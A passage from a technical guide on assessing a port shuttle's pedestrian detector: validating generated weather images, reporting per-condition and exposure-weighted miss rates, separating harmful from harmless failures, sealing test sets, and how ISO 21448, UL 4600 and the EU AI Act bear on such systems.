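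The samples are too small to show that the two effects agree as closely as they appear to. If all the pedestrians are independent, the 95% interval for the effect of real snow runs from about 5 to 19 points, and the interval for the real effect minus the generated one runs from about −5 to +9 points. The generated snow could therefore understate the harm by 9 points, nearly as much as the whole effect it predicts.

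The team should write down its grounds for rejecting a style before it sees these results. The exact limits are a matter of judgement, but they might look like this:

| Check | Reject the style if |
|---|---|
| Labels | The generator has added, removed or moved more than 1% of the pedestrians |
| Own-style control | The generator alone causes more than a third of the total rise in misses |
| Real images | The real and generated effects differ by more than 5 points, and the 95% interval excludes zero |
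| Kind of failure | The detector misses clearly different kinds of pedestrian in real and generated images |

The generator accounts for 3 of the 13 points here, or 23%, and the two effects differ by only 2 points. The team can keep the style if it also passes the checks on labels and on the kind of failure. But passing does not show that the style is accurate, because with a small real set the team will reject only a very bad style. To use the style to estimate a miss rate, the team would want the whole interval for the difference between the effects to lie within 5 points of zero. This would take about 670 real pedestrians with snow and 670 without, even if the two effects agreed exactly.

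By then, the team would have a good real test set for snow and could measure the miss rate directly. The restyled images would still be useful for places and strengths of snowfall that nobody has photographed, but the team would have to repeat the comparison after any major change to the detector or the generator. For most entries it makes more sense to collect a small real set, use it to throw out bad styles, and use the remaining styles to find the detector's weaknesses.

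Real images no longer work as a check if the team also uses them to adjust the style. If the team revises a prompt twenty times until the detector's miss rate is 19% in both real and restyled snow, the match doesn't show that the restyled images predict failures on other real ones. The team should adjust the style using one group of real images and check it against another group, taken on different days. If an entry has no real images, its style has passed only the checks on labels and generator damage, and the team should report this next to the miss rate.

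## Reading the results and deciding whether the system may be used

By spring, the shuttle's team has miss rates for several dozen situations, some from photographs and some from restyled images. The operator wants to know whether the shuttle may run. The team can't decide this from an average over all the images, because that average depends on how many images of each kind they happened to collect.

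### One line per situation

A results table should give each situation its own row. In this invented extract, each reference set shows the same number of people at the same places, but without the rain, snow or fog. The ranges are 95% intervals, and "at most" marks the upper end of such an interval.

| Situation | Missed in real images | Rise over reference images | Missed in the path, too close to stop | Missed in restyled images |
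|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | – | 5 (0.5%, at most 1.2%) | – |
| Rain | 24 of 300 (8%) | 2 points (−2 to 6) | 3 (1%, at most 2.9%) | 7% |
| Snow | 30 of 200 (15%) | 8 points (2 to 14) | 9 (4.5%, at most 8.3%) | 13% |
| Fog on an unlit quay | 18 of 60 (30%) | 20 points (6 to 34) | 9 (15%, at most 26%) | style rejected |
| Person behind wet glass | no images | – | – | no images |

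The interval for rain includes zero, so the team can't yet tell whether rain makes the detector worse. The restyled images have a separate column because they would otherwise dominate the combined result. If the team added 2,000 restyled snow images to the 200 real ones, the combined miss rate would be 13.2% with a very narrow interval, but that rate would mostly reflect how the detector performs on generated snow.

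### Harmful and harmless failures

The column for people in the path follows a distinction that O'Brien and colleagues made in 2019. They sort each run of a system into one of three outcomes:

- **Success:** the system completes its task and harms nobody.
- **Task failure:** it doesn't complete the task, but harms nobody.
- **Harmful failure:** it causes harm, whether or not it completes the task.

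It is a task failure if the shuttle mistakes a bollard for a person, stops, and stays there. Hitting a worker is a harmful failure, even if the shuttle still arrives on time.

To apply this to photographs, the team needs a rule for which misses could cause harm. It could count a miss as harmful if the person is in the shuttle's path and within its stopping distance, which is about 13 metres at 20 km/h. At 10 km/h, the stopping distance is less than 5 metres under the same assumptions, so driving more slowly in snow would make some of these misses harmless without changing the detector.

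A rule for single images is only a rough guide, because missing someone 20 metres away once does no harm if the detector finds them a second later, but repeated misses do. Where the team has video, it should check whether the detector found each person in time for the vehicle to stop. False alarms can also cause harm, since sudden braking may throw a standing passenger to the floor.

### Weighting each outcome by exposure

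O'Brien and colleagues predict how often each outcome will occur in service by re-weighting the test results. They divide the possible situations into $D$ regions that don't overlap and test the system in each one:

$$P(\text{outcome}) \approx \sum_{d=1}^{D} p_d\,\frac{n_d}{N_d}$$

Here $p_d$ is the share of cases in service that fall in region $d$, $N_d$ is the number of tests in that region, and $n_d$ is the number of those tests that had the outcome. The calculation is done once for each of the three outcomes, and the results add up to 1.

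They tried this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal up to 50 inches away while an obstacle crossed its path. A small neural network moved the robot five inches forwards or backwards every second. Three numbers described each scenario: the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the distance to the goal. In 100,000 random scenarios, the robot succeeded in 90.35%, failed harmlessly in 4.18% and hit the obstacle in 5.47%.

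The researchers divided the range of each number into ten equal parts, which gave 1,000 regions with about 100 tests each. They then predicted the results for four new mixes of scenarios, such as one with only distant goals and mostly slow obstacles. In another 100,000 simulations of each mix, all three outcomes were within 2 percentage points of the predictions.

### Why the method is less reliable for images

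The robot experiment met assumptions that don't hold for camera images. The three numbers described each scenario completely, apart from some simulated sensor noise. But "snow at dusk" describes countless different images, and the detector may find the person in one and miss them in another. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave images to later work.

Re-weighting also assumes that the failure rate within a region is the same in service as in the test. If the team photographed only light snow, the 15% miss rate is a poor guide to how often the system will miss in a blizzard, even if the operator knows exactly how often it snows.

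Every region needs at least one test, and in practice many more. The shuttle's five attributes, with four values each, have 1,024 combinations, but the extract above contains only 1,560 people. The team therefore has to group situations coarsely, which makes it more likely that conditions within a group differ between testing and service.

In *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021) later applied the method to pedestrian detection. They tested an existing detector on 10,000 images from a large American driving dataset and looked for the attributes that best predicted whether it would find a person. They kept three: the brightness of the image, whether the person was in the road, and the type of street. Weather was not among the six most informative attributes. The three attributes gave 60 combinations,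 and the researchers counted everyone in an untested combination as missed.

They then predicted what share of people the system would detect in other images from the same dataset, grouped by day or night and by the number of people. The predictions were off by at most 2.5 percentage points for people outside the road and 5 for people in it. All the predictions for people in the road were too low, partly because the test set had only 484 people in the road, compared with 11,169 outside it, which left more combinations untested.

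The predictions were off by about 10 percentage points on two datasets from other cameras and places. They were too pessimistic for one and too optimistic for the other, which shows German streets. If the prediction for the port were too optimistic by the same amount, a predicted miss rate of 6% would mean a real one of 16%. The operator should therefore use re-weighting to adjust for a different mix of conditions, but not to apply results from one city to another without local test images.

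O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction*, used the network's internal signals instead of the written attributes. They divided labelled test images into regions with similar signals and noted the failure rate in each. They then assigned unlabelled images from a new place to the matching regions and counted any that fell outside the tested ranges as "unknown". For one network and dataset, they predicted a failure rate of 10%, with another 11% of images unknown. The true failure rate was 12%.

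The shuttle's team could use the share of unknown images as an early warning before it labels any port footage. But the experiment used small image patches that either contained a pedestrian or didn't. A detector has to search the whole image, and if it misses someone, there is no patch to check.

### The shuttle's total

Suppose the shares below describe a whole year at the port:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution | Harmful misses | Contribution |
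|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 80% | 5% | 4.0 points | 0.5% | 0.40 points |
| Rain | 15% | 8% | 1.2 points | 1% | 0.15 points |
| Snow | 4% | 15% | 0.6 points | 4.5% | 0.18 points |
| Fog on an unlit quay | 1% | 30% | 0.3 points | 15% | 0.15 points |
| Total | 100% | | 6.1% | | 0.88% |

The weighted miss rate is 6.1%. The plain average of the four rates is 14.5%, because it treats fog and dry weather as equally common. Pooling all 1,560 people gives 7.8%, which depends on how many people the team recorded in each condition. Only the weighted figure estimates the share of people the detector will miss in service. Its interval is roughly 4.9% to 7.3%, which accounts for chance variation in the four miss rates but not for errors in the shares used as weights.

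The shares have to refer to encounters with people, not hours of operation. A weather archive shows how often there is fog, but fewer people may be on the quay when it is foggy. The team shouldn't use the detector to count encounters, because it misses 30% of people in fog and would make encounters in fog look rarer than they are. People should count the encounters in a random sample of footage, and also use the laser scanner's data where the camera image is unclear.

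### What the total hides

Fog contributes so little to the total miss rate that the detector could become much worse in fog without anyone noticing. Suppose a new version misses 4.5% of people in dry weather instead of 5%, but 60% in fog instead of 30%. The total falls from 6.1% to 6.0%, so the new version looks slightly better even though it misses twice as many people in fog.

The total also doesn't show how dangerous the misses are. Snow and fog together account for 5% of encounters and 15% of misses, but 38% of harmful misses. Much of that risk is concentrated among people who work outdoors on winter nights.

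The annual figure is also too low for the winter, so an operator deciding whether to use the system in January needs to know what share of that month's encounters happen in each type of weather. If 45% are in dry weather, 25% in rain, 25% in snow and 5% in fog, the miss rate is 9.5% and the rate of harmful misses is 2.35%, which is nearly three times the annual rate of harmful misses.

The four shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a condition that nobody listed or tested. Suppose 2% of encounters belong to such a condition, with a miss rate of $u$:

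$$\text{total} = 0.98 \times 6.1\% + 0.02 \times u$$

The total rises to 8.0% if the detector misses everyone in that condition, and to 7.0% if it misses half of them. If the condition made up 10% of encounters, missing everyone would bring the total to 15.5%.

The operator can limit this uncertainty by having people compare randomly chosen encounters with the list. If 300 independent encounters all match a tested situation, the share of unmatched encounters is probably below 1%, so they can add at most about one percentage point to the total. The estimate of how many situations the experts missed can't replace this check because it doesn't include how often those situations occur.

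### Choosing what to do

The team should set its limits before it sees the results and apply them to each condition separately. Suppose it allows the shuttle to run in a condition only if the upper bound on the rate of harmful misses is below 3%. Dry weather passes at 1.2%, rain barely passes at 2.9%, and snow and fog fail.

**Narrowing the operating domain** is the fastest remedy. Excluding snow and fog keeps 95% of the shuttle's encounters and lowers the rate of harmful misses from 0.88% to 0.58%. But the shuttle needs a signal when an excluded condition begins. Sea fog can arrive during a trip, so the operator needs a visibility sensor on the quay and a safe place for the shuttle to wait.

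The robot experiment shows how well a simple limit can work. All the collisions in the first test occurred with goals at least 38.47 inches away. The researchers therefore capped the goal distance given to the network at half an inch below that, and collisions fell from 5.47% to 0.007%. The success rate rose to 95.19%, because the robot waited for the obstacle to pass and then usually still went far enough to succeed. Failures at the port are unlikely to have such a sharp boundary.

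Gathering more training data helps most when the detector misses pedestrians that people can see in the image. After retraining, the team has to test every condition again, because retraining can improve detection in snow while making it worse in rain.

Ferreira and colleagues argue that a backup sensor can help when noise or weather degrades an image, but not when a familiar object has unfamiliar attributes, such as a person in winter clothing. This is too pessimistic for a slow shuttle. A laser scanner may not recognise someone in a survival suit as a person, but the shuttle can stop for any solid object in its path, which a car in fast traffic can't do safely. The team still has to test both sensors in the same fog.

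The team can add a monitor, which it should test on the same images as the detector. The monitor might flag 15 of the 18 people the detector missed in fog, but also 20 of the 42 it found. Only 5% of people would then be missed without a warning, but the shuttle would stop for 58% of the people it meets in fog. A monitor like this does little more than exclude fog from the operating domain, and a visibility sensor may do that more cheaply.

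The operator should refuse to use the system if a common condition exceeds the limit and no remedy brings it down, or if a situation that could kill someone has no real test images. The operator can approve a limited trial to collect the missing images, at walking pace and with an attendant who can brake. But attendants get bored, so the operator also needs evidence that they react in time during the trial.

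### Why a used test set wears out

If the developers retrain the network on the snow images it failed on, snow becomes part of the training distribution. New snow images from other days can show whether the network handles snow better, but they no longer measure how it performs in an unfamiliar condition.

Test results become less reliable when developers repeatedly use the same images to choose between versions of a network, even if they never train on those images. Suppose they test 20 versions on the same 200 people in snow, and every version has a true miss rate of 15%. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best version will appear to miss only about 10% by chance. Real versions share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but it always favours the chosen version.

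The remedy is to seal part of the test set:

1. Divide the images by day, place and volunteer before anyone runs the detector on them. Restyled copies stay with their originals.
2. Give the sealed part to someone outside the development team. The developers may read the specification but not see the images.
3. Fix the network and all its settings before each sealed test, and record a digital fingerprint of the files.
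4. Return only the figures that the decision needs, and log every test, including failed ones.
5. If the developers need to see the failures, move those images to the open part and photograph new ones.

The sealed part also has to be large enough to estimate the miss rate precisely. If it holds 67 of the 200 people in snow and the detector misses 10 of them, the interval for the miss rate runs from 8% to 25%. It therefore makes sense to seal more images of the situations the decision depends on and fewer of the others.

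Even after the network has trained on every listed situation, the team can estimate how well it performs in unfamiliar ones. The team can train a copy without any images of snow, test it on snow, and repeat this for several other situations. The shuttle still runs the network trained on all the data. If the copies miss 40% of people in the situations left out of their training, the operator has good reason to assume a high value of $u$ for unlisted conditions.

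### What standards ask for

ISO 21448 (2022) is the car industry's standard for harm that occurs without a broken part. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025). Developers must reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. An expert list makes some unknown scenarios known, and a test set shows which of them are hazardous for a particular detector. The standard's remedies include changing the function, improving or duplicating sensors, and adding fail-safe mechanisms.

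The standard sets no maximum miss rate. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises it for offering little quantitative guidance. The paper derives requirements for the detector from an acceptable accident rate, using four probabilities: that perception fails, that the situation makes the failure dangerous, that nobody prevents the accident, and that the accident causes harm of a given severity.

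For the shuttle, the rate of harmful misses covers the first two. Suppose the shuttle meets 50 people an hour. At a rate of 0.88%, it would have 0.44 harmful misses an hour. If one in a thousand of these misses leads to a collision, and one collision in ten causes a serious injury, the shuttle would cause 0.000044 serious injuries an hour, or one in about 23,000 hours. Yu and colleagues cite human-driving benchmarks of 0.00000015 to 0.00000068 accidents an hour, which are 65 to 290 times lower.

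That comparison is rough, because the benchmarks come from ordinary road traffic and the calculation treats every miss in a single image as a missed encounter. The one-in-a-thousand figure is also a guess, and the result depends on it as much as on the test set. The operator needs evidence for that figure, such as how often workers step aside or attendants brake in time.

Other documents deal more directly with machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including its training data. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. The American standard UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, but sets no pass marks for performance. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024,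 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects applicants to define the network's operating domain, show that their data cover it, and keep the test data separate from the training data.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy and how they were measured.

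Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum level of accuracy and names no test. Instead, it asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's provisions. A manufacturer could meet the duty to state accuracy by giving a single average, but a port operator would find a table showing accuracy in each situation far more useful.

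These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the planned harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

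Article 15 will probably not apply directly to the shuttle, even in 2028. Section B of *Annex I*, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the EU's approval rules for motor vehicles. Only a few articles of the amended Act apply to products under the laws in that section, and Article 15 is not one of them. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs had already noted in *ai act and the auto sector* that only certain provisions apply directly to such vehicles.

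A low-speed shuttle may count as machinery instead. The 2026 regulation also moved machinery to Section B, but it requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Aviation keeps its own system, but the Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). The operator should first find out which law covers the vehicle, then ask the approval authority what evidence it expects.

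### Questions for an assessor

- Which conditions will the system meet in service, and who compared the written operating domain with the actual place?
- Did at least two groups list situations separately, and what did each find that the other missed?
- Which entries have no real images, and how does the decision treat them?
- How many separate days, places and people does each result come from?
- Where do the exposure figures come from, and do they count encounters or hours?
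- What makes a miss harmful, at what speed, and did the team write that rule before it saw the results?
- Which restyled results has the team checked against real images, and with which versions of the generator and detector?
- Who holds the sealed images, and how many versions of the network have they tested on them?
- If the operating domain excludes a condition, how does the shuttle learn that it has begun, and what does it do then?
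- In which conditions do the camera and its backup fail together?
- Which changes to the network, the camera or the route require a new test?
- Who reviews incidents and near misses, and can that person take the shuttle out of service?
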